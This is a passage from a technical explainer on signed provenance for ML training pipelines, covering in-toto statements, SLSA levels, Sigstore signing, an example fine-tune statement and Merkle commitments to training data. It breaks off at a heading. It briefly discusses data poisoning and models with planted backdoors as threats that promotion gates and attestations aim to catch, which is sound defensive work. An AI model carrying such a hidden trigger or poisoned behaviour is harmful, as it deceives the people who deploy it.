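# Provenance Attestation for Model Training and Build Pipelines

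## How signed provenance works in software, and what a training pipeline adds

Provenance attestation is the practice of issuing signed records of the inputs, process and machines used to produce a digital artifact. Engineers developed it for the software supply chain, the steps that turn source code into a program other people install. Developers of machine-learning models have begun to use it because people who use a trained model also receive a file they did not see being made.

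Attacks on the build process explain much of the demand for provenance records. In the SolarWinds compromise, attackers got into the company's build platform, the system that turns source code into finished programs, and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. A careful review of the source code would have found nothing wrong. Detecting such an attack requires evidence about the build itself.

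### Digests, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash function turns any quantity of bytes into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. Under SHA-256, the most common such function, the digest of a file containing only the word "hello" is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the h produces a completely different digest, which begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a digest can identify a file's exact contents, regardless of its filename.

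A digest doesn't identify who published the file. Suppose Ana publishes a file and signs its digest with her private key, a secret number that only she should have. Boris downloads the file, computes its digest, and checks Ana's signature with her public key, which anyone may have. The check fails if even one byte changed in transit. If it passes, Boris knows that someone with Ana's private key signed this exact file. He still doesn't know whether the file was built from the source code on Ana's website or from a version that she, or someone who stole her key, had altered.

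An attestation can supply that. It is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact, which it identifies by digest. Here the build service would sign a statement naming itself, the file's digest, and the exact version of Ana's source code it built from. Boris can compare this with what he expects and reject a file built from the wrong repository. An attestation may also cover a code review or a test run. One that describes how the artifact was made is called a provenance attestation.

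Package registries are public libraries from which programmers download each other's code. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a registry's signature proves that the bytes match what somebody uploaded, so it protects against a tampered mirror. But a release that a thief uploads with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, and released malicious versions in two ways. The early versions came out of the project's own release workflow and carried valid attestations. Those attestations were accurate even though the files were malicious, because the workflow had produced them. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and investigators could tell it apart from the first because it had no attestations.

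### In-toto statements and layouts

Most provenance in software uses a format from in-toto, a framework that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation hosts. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has four parts:

- the type, which identifies the version of the statement format;
- the subject, one or more artifacts, each with its digest and an optional name;
- the predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim that follows, so that software knows how to read it;
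- the predicate, the claims themselves.

A signature then covers the whole attestation. Software matches subjects only by digest, so a file's attestations still apply if the file is renamed, but not if a single byte changes.

In a guest post for SLSA (2023), in-toto maintainers work through a chain of these statements for an imaginary program. One statement records the checkout of a particular commit, a fixed version of the source code. Others record that a reviewer approved this commit and that its tests passed. All of them have the commit as their subject. The provenance statement has the finished program as its subject and lists the same commit among the inputs, so the shared digest links the review to the program. Further statements about the program record which files the build opened and which compiler protections were on.

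Such statements are still only evidence. If nobody reviewed the code, the review statement will be missing, but this raises no alarm unless a rule requires one. In-toto's older idea, the layout, is such a rule. In-toto's *Getting started* guide describes a layout as a file in which the project owner lists the steps of the supply chain, the people or machines that may perform each step (called functionaries and identified by their keys), and the files each step may use and produce. The owner signs the layout and gives it an expiry date. *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presented the framework and reported its effectiveness against 30 past supply chain compromises.

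Each functionary runs a step through an in-toto tool, which records the command and the files before and after it runs. The functionary signs this record, called a link file. At the end, a verifier checks that the layout carries the owner's signature and has not expired, that an authorized functionary signed each step, and that the files satisfy the layout's rules. One kind of rule requires a step's input to match an earlier step's output, so verification fails if someone swaps the source code between tagging a release and packaging it.

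The guarantees depend on how well the layout is written. The tool records only the files that the operator passes to it. The rules permit any file they do not forbid, so the guide recommends ending most steps with a rule that forbids all other files.

### What the SLSA levels cover

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that defines what a record must contain and how far it should be trusted, both of which in-toto leaves open. It is now at version 1.2 and has separate tracks for builds and source code.

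SLSA's *Build* track assumes a platform that many customers share. A customer defines the steps of a job, and the platform's control plane, which the customer cannot alter, starts it. From level 2 upwards, the control plane also issues the provenance. The track's levels differ mainly in how hard the provenance is to falsify.

| Build level | Requirement | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
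| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from a commit that is not in the official repository |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform keeps jobs apart and keeps the signing key away from them | Tampering during the build, by insiders, other customers or thieves with stolen credentials |

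Forging provenance at SLSA level 1 takes no skill. Level 2 requires a deliberate attack, which may still be easy, and it deters employees largely because they could lose their jobs for trying. Level 3 requires exploiting a vulnerability, which SLSA describes as beyond the capabilities of most adversaries.

Even level 3 of SLSA requires only a best effort to list dependencies, the files that the job fetches and uses, though the platform must record every parameter the customer sets. This gap matters for models because training data would count as a dependency. An early draft had a fourth level that required a full list of dependencies, hermetic builds (which can use only inputs declared in advance) and reproducible builds (which give identical output when repeated). Version 1.0 dropped that level, and its requirements are now listed as ideas for the future.

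SLSA's *Source* track, introduced in version 1.2, covers what happens before the build. Level 1 requires version control. At level 2, the system that hosts the code must preserve the history of changes and issue provenance for each new revision. Level 3 adds enforcement of the organization's own technical rules, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. Claims about a control start from the revision at which it took effect, and they start over if the organization turns it off temporarily. Two-person review could have caught the SushiSwap attack, in which a contractor with access to the repository added code that redirected cryptocurrency to himself.

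The SLSA specification excludes code quality and malicious producers from its scope. A badly written program can reach Build level 3, and SpySheriff, a malicious product presented as anti-spyware, could have shipped with flawless provenance. A level also applies only to a single build, not to its dependencies, because if every dependency had to match, each project would have to wait for those at the start of the supply chain. Users can apply the levels to each dependency separately, but there is no single level for the whole dependency tree.

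### Signing without long-lived keys

All of this depends on signatures, and private keys can leak. Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing project, ties signatures to identities instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a training workflow. The workflow presents a token from an identity provider, which identifies it as a particular person or automated job. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, an append-only public record in which anyone altering or removing entries can be detected, and the workflow receives proof of its entry. A user can check the signature long after the certificate expires, because the log entry is evidence that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

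Such a log is usually a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single root digest remains, which it signs and publishes. To prove that an entry is present, the operator provides the neighbouring digests on the path from the entry to the root, about 30 of them in a log of a billion entries. The verifier recomputes the root from the entry and these digests and compares it with the published root. Rewriting an old entry changes the root, and anyone who kept an earlier root can show the discrepancy.

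The log lets a company detect a rogue insider who signs models in its name, but only if someone there monitors it. Sigstore presents the log as a defence against such insiders, though it does not prevent them from signing. Identity-based signing also makes the workflow, rather than the key, the target for attackers. Nesbitt notes that when a registry accepts a workflow's identity as the publishing credential, whoever takes over the workflow can publish.

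Checking provenance is laborious too. *One Signed Answer* (2026), a post from the project behind Kubernetes, the popular system for running containers, lists what a user must know for every project to verify the provenance of Kubernetes' container images (packaged programs): who builds each image, which identity signs for it, which builder it claims and which repository it comes from. Few people do these checks in practice.

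SLSA's *Verification summary* format lets the user check one signature instead of making all these checks. A verifier examines the artifact and its attestations against a written policy, then signs a short statement with the artifact's digest, the policy, the time, the result and the levels reached. The statement can also list the number of dependencies at each level, for example five at Build level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1. The producer can keep the details of the build confidential, which would suit a model developer who does not want to publish a list of training data. However, the user has to trust the verifier's judgement as well as the build platform's record.

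### A training pipeline and its weak points

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) list what goes into building one: datasets, source code, machine-learning frameworks and sometimes an already trained model. They consider the supply chain risks mostly the same as in software. That seems right for an attack that swaps a file on a server, but data is a harder case, as the stages of a typical pipeline show.

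The developer first collects text from web crawls, licensed archives and other sources, then filters it and removes duplicates. An outsider without access to the developer's systems can plant material on a web page that the crawler will visit. An insider can edit a filter, or change a file between its approval and its use. SLSA stops tracing software at its source, which it defines as something that people directly wrote or reviewed. Nobody reviews a whole web crawl, so tracing training data has no equivalent stopping point.

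In pretraining, a program shows the model this text piece by piece and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece better. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Someone could tamper with the training code, a library it loads, the settings that determine the mix of data, or a checkpoint that the job later resumes from.

Post-training covers everything done to the weights after pretraining, such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good outputs. Its datasets are much smaller, so an attacker can alter a given share of the data by changing fewer records. An attacker can also target the scoring system. Many teams start at this stage with someone else's base model and inherit whatever was done to it earlier.

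Evaluation does not change the weights, but a developer might test one checkpoint and release another, by accident or on purpose. An attestation that ties the results to the tested checkpoint's digest would expose the switch. Conversion then rewrites the weights in another file format or at lower numerical precision. This produces a file with a new digest, so earlier attestations no longer match it, and a malicious converter could also tamper with the weights. Finally, the developer releases the model by uploading the file to a model hub such as Hugging Face, where the familiar risks are stolen accounts and lookalike names.

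Maruseac and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that model hubs offered no indication that an uploaded model matched what its training was meant to produce, and no way to trace the model to its creator. Their model-signing project, which staff from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed, addresses part of this problem. The developer signs the model during training, and others check the signature at upload, at deployment and whenever the model becomes an input to another model. This protects the file from the moment it is signed.

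A signature on a model file identifies who vouched for its bytes. If the training workflow signed the file, the certificate also identifies that workflow, which gives some information about the model's origin. But the signature is not a provenance record, because it doesn't list the datasets, code or settings used in training. A model trained on poisoned data still passes the signature check. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step.

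Taking that step means adapting a method made for compilers, which fits training poorly in several ways. The most obvious problem is the size of the data. In the guest post's example, one commit digest identifies the entire source code. A corpus of ten trillion tokens (fragments of words), at roughly four bytes each, takes up about 40 terabytes, spread across many files from many sources. One digest can still cover all of it, but somebody has to define exactly what the digest covers and keep the data available for anyone who wants to check.

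The length of training jobs also makes them harder to record. An ordinary software build takes minutes or hours in an environment that the platform creates for it and then discards. A large training job runs for weeks on thousands of chips, and in that time machines fail, the job restarts from a checkpoint, and engineers change settings. A record that describes a single uninterrupted run would leave out much of what shaped the weights.

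The most serious difference is that a trained model is harder to check than a compiled program. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is a 140-gigabyte file of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading it what the training data contained or whether someone added a hidden behaviour. A compiled program is also hard to read, but specialists can disassemble it. If its build is reproducible, anyone with the source can recompile it and compare digests, which may expose a false provenance statement. A second training run from the same inputs rarely produces the same bytes, so a false statement about a model can go undetected even when someone honestly tries to repeat the training.

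## Describing a training run in a provenance statement

A training job can use the provenance format that build platforms already have, with few changes. SLSA defines the format as an in-toto predicate with two parts. The build definition holds the job's inputs, and the run details hold facts about one execution. Most facts about a training run clearly belong in one part or the other. Some could go in several places, and the choice affects how much a consumer has to check.

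### The fields and what they hold

The first field is the build type, which identifies a template for the job. It is a URI (an identifier that looks like a web address) and should lead to a document explaining how to start such a job and read its parameters. A developer might define one type for pretraining and another for fine-tuning. Details that are the same for every job of a type, such as the precision of the saved weights, can go in the document instead of the statement.

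External parameters are the values that someone outside the platform chose. For a training job, these are the code repository, settings file, dataset name and base model name that an engineer supplies at launch. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, so the provenance must include them and the consumer must check them.

Internal parameters are values that the platform sets, such as the driver version or the type of accelerator (the chip that does the training arithmetic). They are optional, and consumers need not check them, because anyone who accepts the provenance already trusts the platform. They help people repeat or debug the run. A parameter can be internal in one run and external in another. For example, the parallelism layout (how a job splits the model and data across chips) is external if the engineer sets it and internal if the scheduler picks it to suit the free machines.

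Resolved dependencies are the files that the job fetched, each listed with its location and digest. They include the code commit, the container image, the base checkpoint and the data manifest, which lists the dataset's files and their digests. The manifest's root digest takes up one line, however large the corpus. SLSA separates the name an engineer gave from the bytes it resolved to. For example, "the latest support-chat dataset" is an external parameter, while the digest of the manifest that the platform loaded is a dependency.

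The builder identity names the platform, which includes everything a consumer must trust for the record to be true, including the hardware and the staff. In SLSA, this field alone is meant to determine the build level, so a platform that has modes with different security must give each mode its own identity. This would apply to training clusters because engineers often want to log in to a running job. A cluster that allows logins in one mode and forbids them in another would need two builder identities.

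Run metadata consists of the run's identifier, start time and finish time. Byproducts are other files worth keeping, such as logs. SLSA advises platforms to list only byproducts that are likely to be useful later and hard to reproduce. Intermediate checkpoints meet both conditions, since someone can use them to check part of a run and regenerating them takes a lot of compute.

| Fact about the run | Where it goes |
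|---|---|
| Training code | Repository in external parameters, commit in resolved dependencies |
| Container image | Resolved dependencies |
| Training data | Dataset name in external parameters, manifest root in resolved dependencies |
| Base checkpoint | Model name in external parameters, digest in resolved dependencies |
| Hyperparameters and seeds | Settings file in the code repository, or external parameters if set at launch |
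| Data order | Settings file, if the seed and loading code determine it; otherwise byproducts |
| Parallelism layout | Settings file, or internal parameters if the scheduler chooses it |
| Accelerator and driver versions | Internal parameters |
| Logs and intermediate checkpoints | Byproducts |

Hyperparameters, the settings that control how training changes the weights, could fill pages of the statement if each one were listed as an external parameter. SLSA recommends keeping such settings in a file next to the source code. The commit digest then covers them, and the consumer has nothing more to compare. This makes the statement less informative, because someone who wants to know the learning rate has to open the repository, and a commercial developer may not allow that.

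A platform can also add its own fields. Consumers generally ignore fields they don't recognise, so SLSA advises that ignoring an added field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. A field recording that lawyers cleared the training data follows this rule, but one recording that the job trained on evaluation questions breaks it, because a consumer whose software doesn't recognise the field would accept a model it would otherwise reject.

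### A statement for an 8-billion-parameter fine-tune

Suppose a company called Larch fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter base model on customer-support conversations, using a cloud provider's training service. The statement below is abridged, with shortened digests and plain names where the format requires URIs.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "larch-support-8b",
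      "digest": { "sha256": "4be19c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "cloud/fine-tune/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "larch/finetune",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.3",
        "config": "configs/support-8b.yaml",
        "baseModel": "base-8b",
        "dataset": "support-chats-2026-08"
      },
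      "internalParameters": {
        "accelerators": "16 x NVIDIA H100",
        "driver": "580.65"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "code",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "7d20fa..." } },
        { "name": "container image",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c85f03..." } },
        { "name": "base checkpoint",
          "digest": { "sha256": "19ae77..." } },
        { "name": "data manifest root",
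          "digest": { "sha256": "e3026b..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "cloud/training/locked" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-48213",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-14T08:02:11Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-09-14T17:46:03Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "training log",
          "digest": { "sha256": "a7714d..." } }
      ]
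    }
  }
}
```

The seed, the learning rate and the parallelism layout are in the settings file, which the commit digest covers. The subject needs some care because a model of this size, about 16 gigabytes, usually comes as several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest that lists the digest of every file. Other documents, including SLSA provenance, can then refer to the whole model by a root digest computed over that manifest. The digest in Larch's subject is a root digest of this kind.

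Suppose a bank wants to use the model. Before reading any statement, its security team writes down which platforms it trusts, which key may sign for each, and the highest SLSA level it trusts each platform for. It trusts the cloud provider's locked mode up to level 3. The team also records the inputs it expects for this model's training run: the fine-tuning template, Larch's official repository, a tagged release, and the agreed settings file, base model and dataset.

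The bank's software then follows the order SLSA recommends. It verifies the signature, compares the subject with the digest of the files the bank downloaded, confirms that the predicate is SLSA provenance, and looks up the level for that key and builder. It then compares the build type and external parameters with the expected values. SLSA leaves the last step, checking the dependencies, to the consumer. The bank compares the base checkpoint's digest with the one the base model's developer published, and the manifest root with one an auditor approved. Everything matches, so the bank accepts the model.

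Small changes would lead to a rejection. If a Larch employee had launched the job from a personal copy of the repository, the provenance would be genuine but the repository would not match. If an engineer had added a launch option called "extraData", the bank's software would find an unexpected parameter, which SLSA advises rejecting. If someone had trained the model on a workstation and signed it with their own private key, it would get level 1 by default, but the bank requires level 3.

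The weak part of this procedure is deciding what to expect. One method SLSA suggests is to accept the first version of a package and raise an alarm when the provenance of a later version differs. That works for a program whose repository stays the same for years. A fine-tuned model usually gets new data with each release, so the manifest root will change for good reasons and set off the alarm each time. The bank therefore needs Larch or an auditor to tell it the right root through a channel that an attacker can't easily alter. SLSA suggests, for example, requiring two people to agree to any change in the published expectations.

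### How complete the dependency list must be

The bank would also accept a model trained on undeclared data. Suppose Larch's training script downloads another 50,000 conversations from a storage server after the job starts, and the platform doesn't record the download. The statement would list the same four dependencies as before, and every check would pass. The requirements in SLSA version 1.2 don't rule this out at any level.

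| Build level | External parameters | Resolved dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best effort | Best effort |
| 2 | Should be complete, but some may be missing | Best effort, and the customer's own job may write the list |
| 3 | Must be complete | Best effort, but the platform must generate or verify each entry |

At level 2, the training team may supply its own list of datasets. At level 3, the entries should be accurate, but the list can still be incomplete. Level 3 requires the platform to isolate each job, but isolation in SLSA's sense only excludes influences that the job did not request, so it doesn't stop a training script from downloading a dataset that the list omits.

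Gaps of this kind matter less in ordinary software, where a scanner can often recognise an undeclared library in the finished program. A scanner can't identify a model's datasets from its weights in the same way. Datasets are also harder to record. Google Cloud describes them as a new class of dependency and considers the tools for storing, changing and retrieving them less mature than the tools for code.

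Leaving a dataset out also makes acceptance more likely. A shorter list passes more easily if the bank requires every listed dataset to be on its approved list, or if it bans a particular dataset. SLSA's advice on added fields is meant to prevent this problem, where a missing entry turns a rejection into an acceptance.

A consumer has two partial remedies. The first is to read the repository, if it has access, and look for the download command in the script. The commit digest covers the script but fixes only the address of the data, so whoever runs the server can still change the data. The second is to rely on a platform that promises more than level 3 requires. An earlier version of the provenance format had a field for stating whether the lists were complete. SLSA removed it in version 1.0 and now expects the platform to explain completeness in the documentation for its builder identity.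 A training service that blocks undeclared downloads could promise complete lists in that documentation, and the bank could accept models only from that builder.

### A demonstration and a proposed gate

Google (2023) argued on its security blog that signatures and SLSA provenance would help secure models as they do other software. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept of this idea in Sigstore's model-transparency repository, trains a model on CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny images, using either the TensorFlow or PyTorch framework. It then saves the model in one of six formats and generates provenance for it. One version runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's hosted build service, and another on Google Cloud.

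According to *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions*, the GitHub version uses SLSA's existing level 3 generator, and users can check the resulting provenance with the ordinary SLSA verifier. The person who starts the job chooses only the file format. This makes the training run about as easy as possible to check against a consumer's policy, because there is only one external parameter and it has a handful of allowed values.

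The demonstration does not yet cover training that needs accelerators or takes many hours, which excludes every large language model. It also doesn't fully support models that TensorFlow saves as a directory of files, because provenance and model signing compute different digests for these. Until both produce the same digest, a consumer can't simply match a signature to a provenance statement by digest.

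*SLSA for Models* also suggests that if someone finds a vulnerability in a training framework after models are released, a developer can use provenance to look up which models it affected and retrain them. The same search would work for a poisoned dataset, but would miss any model whose dependency list omitted that dataset.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, start from what the buyer of a model should demand. They divide the evidence into two lists. Training claims describe how a model came about:

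- the datasets, their versions or digests, and how the run sampled from them;
- the training scripts, configuration and commits;
- the libraries and the container image;
- the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and seeds;
- the accelerator type and the driver and toolchain versions;
- the start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the digests of the output.

Release claims cover how to use the model safely: its name and digest, its file format, whether it comes with its own code, malware scan results, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions it needs at runtime. The training claims would be in-toto predicates signed with Sigstore. The release claims would go in a CycloneDX bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

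Nearly all of the training claims fit into the SLSA fields above. However, the list has no counterpart to the builder identity, which determines how far the rest of a SLSA statement can be trusted, so the signature would have to supply it. The list also has no separate entry for the base checkpoint, although the paper's threat model concerns a pre-trained model that somebody fine-tunes. Tan and colleagues would record some settings, such as driver versions, only as hashes to keep them confidential, but a consumer can't check whether a hashed version number is above some minimum. Anyone could also recover short values like these by hashing the few hundred plausible ones and looking for a match.

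A promotion gate then determines whether a model may enter a trusted environment. It checks the file format, verifies any signatures and attestations, runs the scans, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can execute code as it loads. The gate quarantines the file and records what is missing and how to fix it, such as by converting it to a safer format. If the team also loads the model in a sandbox and sees it start unexpected processes, the gate blocks it. The quarantine option makes the gate more practical than a strict pass-or-fail policy, which would reject most of today's models because they have no provenance.

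This position paper plans an evaluation but reports no results, so it is not yet known whether the gate works. Tan and colleagues intend to test it on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates). They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one policy fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless files as well is important.

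### Staged adoption and a rival format

CoSAI expects developers to adopt provenance gradually. At its first maturity level, a developer signs the model as an opaque file. At the second, the signatures link the model to its dependencies, such as the base model it came from. At the third, the developer describes how it made the model in structured attestations, which organisations check automatically against their policies.

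The paper distinguishes three kinds of claim that a signature can support: that a model has a certain digest, that it came from a certain process and inputs, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. In each case the consumer decides whether to trust the signer, and trusts it less if a claim proves false. The risk of losing trust is a weak deterrent to false claims about training, because they are so hard to expose. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, because a signature made only at publication would cover any changes an insider had made since training.

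C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of photos and videos, offers a different format, a signed record called a Content Credential. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the credential to models and datasets. The credential lists "ingredients", each with a digest. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A LoRA adapter has the same two. It is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, and it can't run without the base model.

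C2PA's guidance treats each intermediate checkpoint as a separate model whose ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training data. This suits a long training run better than a single SLSA statement, because a later release can point to the exact checkpoint it branched from. C2PA also recommends credentials for the split between training and test data. It warns that an attacker could poison a model by tampering with that split or with the order of the data.

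C2PA covers less of the training process. It leaves hyperparameters, data-preparation tools and the security of the training environment to future guidance, although an optional assertion can already describe the software and devices that made the model. Its basic credential identifies the signer and lists the ingredients, but C2PA has no equivalent of SLSA's levels for judging how easily the training team could have falsified that list. Developers can use both formats. Atlas CLI, the tool described in *SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) Implementation*, can already generate SLSA provenance alongside other manifests for models and datasets.

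### Evidence of use by large developers

Large companies have adopted signatures to some extent. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that helped write the signing specification, reports in its *Case Study* (2025) that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the specification. These are signatures on finished files, which is CoSAI's first level. When CoSAI published its paper, the software library behind these signatures did not yet support signed provenance, though the paper mentions this as a goal for future releases.

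There is much less evidence for training provenance. Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes the company's own approach, which draws on SLSA and on its internal system for checking software before it runs in production. But as of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly released a signed provenance statement for the training of a large language model. Some may keep such statements internally, which would still help against mistakes and rogue employees, but outsiders can't check them.

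The signatures on NVIDIA's models are in-toto statements, so the abstract of a talk on 6 October 2026 goes slightly too far in describing AI models as still outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials (OpenSSF, 2026). The abstract is more convincing about practical gaps, such as training environments that nobody can verify and records of a model's history that someone could alter unnoticed.

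## Fixing the training data before training starts

Larch's provenance statement covers all of the training data in a single line, which contains the root digest of a data manifest. The root digest is a commitment, a short value that fixes the data now and lets Larch reveal or prove parts of it later. The commitment's usefulness depends on what Larch hashed, when it published the result, and what it did to the data before training.

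### From files to a signed root

A developer can commit to a dataset as the data arrives, in five steps:

1. Choose what to hash. The unit can be a record, such as one web page or conversation, or a shard, a file that holds many records. The exact bytes matter too, because the same text compressed with two different settings gives two digests. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, avoid this by hashing the raw data before any encoding for storage.
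2. Hash each unit and list the digests in a data manifest with the source, version, licence and retrieval date. The hash should cover these details as well as the content. Otherwise someone could relabel a scraped book as a licensed one without changing its digest.
3. Build a Merkle tree over the digests, as transparency logs do.
4. Sign the root and have an outside service timestamp it.
5. Enter the signed root in a transparency log before the training job starts.

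For a dataset of four shards, A to D, the tree combines the digests of A and B into one digest and those of C and D into another, then hashes these two to get the root. To prove that C is in the dataset, the developer supplies C and an inclusion proof, which consists of the digest of D and the combined digest of A and B. Together, these are enough to recompute the root.

Each doubling of the dataset adds only one digest to the inclusion proof. If a 40-terabyte corpus is split into 2^20 shards (about a million) of about 38 megabytes each, the proof for one shard has 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. But the verifier also needs the shard, which holds more than 9,000 documents at 4 kilobytes each. A developer who builds another tree inside each shard can prove that one document is present without showing the others. This adds 14 digests, for a total of 1,088 bytes.

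The hashing itself is practical. Gan and Ghodsi report that a processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte model. At that speed, one process would hash the whole corpus in about a day and a half, and a hundred processes working on different shards would take 20 minutes.

The outside timestamp is necessary because a signature doesn't show when someone made it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) notes that unless a trusted authority supplies the time, the signer relies on a local clock, which an attacker may have set. The paper's system, VAMP, authenticates datasets, training software and models with a design adapted from one for photos and videos. It records each manifest or its digest in a ledger that preserves the order of publication. A newer plugin for MLflow, a tool for recording training experiments,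 uses a public blockchain in the same way. According to its documentation, *Training Provenance*, the plugin can publish a signed commitment to a dataset record without publishing any rows of the dataset.

A developer could still abuse the log by committing to several versions of a dataset, with and without some pirated books, and later pointing to whichever version is convenient. To prevent this, each log entry should identify the training run it is for, and each run should have only one root.

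### Guessable records and missing records

A digest hides a document well only if the document is long and unpredictable. Suppose one of Larch's records contains only a customer's ten-digit phone number. Anyone with its digest can find the number by hashing all ten billion possibilities, which takes a modern graphics chip seconds. This can happen even if Larch keeps the manifest secret, because an inclusion proof for one record contains the digest of the record next to it.

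The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that Larch adds to a record before hashing it. Without the salt, an attacker can't check a guessed phone number against the hash. To prove later that the record is present, Larch hands over the record, its salt and the inclusion proof. Every record needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would expose all the other records to guessing. Ten billion salts of 32 bytes take up 320 gigabytes, but Larch could instead derive them all from one secret key.

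Salts also make it harder for outsiders to check the data. An author could hash her own book and look for a match in a public manifest of unsalted digests, but if the digests are salted, she has to ask the developer.

Proving that a record is absent takes a different kind of tree. If the records are in order of arrival, the developer would have to reveal every digest to show that a certain book isn't among them. If they are sorted by digest, the developer can reveal just two neighbouring entries, one below the book's digest and one above. For a million entries, the proofs that these two are in the tree take 1,280 bytes in total. The verifier also has to know that the whole tree is sorted, since the book could otherwise be somewhere else in it. An auditor can check this once by reading all the digests. Another option is an indexed tree, in which each possible digest has a fixed place, so the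 record is missing if its place is empty.

This conflicts with salting, because a verifier who doesn't know the salt can't work out where the book's record would be. The developer could index the records by something public, such as a web address, but then outsiders could guess addresses and test them. Proofs of absence also cover only exact matches, so the training data could still contain a copy of the book with one comma removed.

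### Four claims about training data

A signed root can easily give the impression that more has been proved than its date. Four claims need to be kept apart, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The data was fixed by a certain date | A signed root with an outside timestamp or log entry |
| The run used this data | The build platform's record of what it loaded, or a check that reruns parts of the training |
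| The run used nothing else | A platform that blocks undeclared inputs |
| The data was clean | Inspection of the data itself |

The commitment alone supports only the claim about the date. Larch could sign the root of a harmless dataset and train on a different one. If the cloud platform attests that it loaded the committed dataset, the bank has evidence that Larch used it, but that evidence is only as trustworthy as the platform. The attestation also doesn't rule out that Larch's script downloaded the 50,000 extra conversations during the run.

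Hashing a dataset doesn't reveal tampering that happened before it was hashed. Gan and Ghodsi cite research on datasets that consist of links to files on other people's websites. When a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the files. If the dataset's publisher signed a digest of each file when compiling the list, anyone who checks their downloads against those digests will detect the change. But if a developer creates the first digests after downloading the replaced files, the commitment records the poisoned version and every later check passes.

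VAMP can detect changes made after signing, such as a thief's or an insider's edits to an approved dataset, but not poisoned data that the dataset's creator collected in good faith. Stokes and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that hash checks on the data, software and model assure the integrity of the whole system. A later section discusses how poisoned but correctly declared data affects a model.

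### From raw text to training sequences

Before training, the developer filters, deduplicates and tokenizes the raw corpus and packs it into sequences, so a root over the raw corpus doesn't match the files that the training job reads. The developer needs a second commitment, to the finished sequences and the order in which the job uses them. To link this commitment to the original sources, the developer also needs a signed statement for each step that records the root of the input, the code and settings, and the root of the output. VAMP's "transformation manifests" serve this purpose by pointing from a derived dataset to the datasets it came from.

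Some steps need more detail in their statements than others:

- **Filtering** removes unwanted documents. Inclusion proofs can show that every document in the output was also in the input, but they can't show that the filter removed the right ones. Anyone with the data can repeat a simple rule, such as dropping pages under 100 words. A classifier may score a borderline page differently on another machine, so the developer should save its decisions. At one bit per document, ten billion decisions take 1.25 gigabytes.
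- **Deduplication** removes repeated text. An article might appear both in a licensed archive and on a site that copied it, and the manifest of the output shows only the source of the copy that was kept. The statement should therefore list the discarded copies too. Methods for finding near-duplicates can depend on random seeds and processing order, so the result is worth saving as well.
- **Tokenization** converts text into numbers that stand for tokens. This is the easiest step to check, because the same tokenizer and library version should give the same numbers. If the statement includes their digests, an auditor can repeat the step on a sample.
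- **Packing** joins documents to fill sequences of a fixed length, such as 8,192 tokens, and may cut off whatever doesn't fit. The developer needs to save a map from each sequence to its documents. Without one, a document could have a valid inclusion proof in the raw corpus although the model saw only half of it.
- **Shuffling** sets the order of the sequences, and the mixing settings determine how often each source appears. A job may repeat one source four times and stop before it reaches all of another. If the seed and loading code don't fully determine the order, the developer has to save it. Ten trillion tokens make about 1.2 billion sequences, whose order fits in about 5 gigabytes.

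### Checking the data as the job reads it

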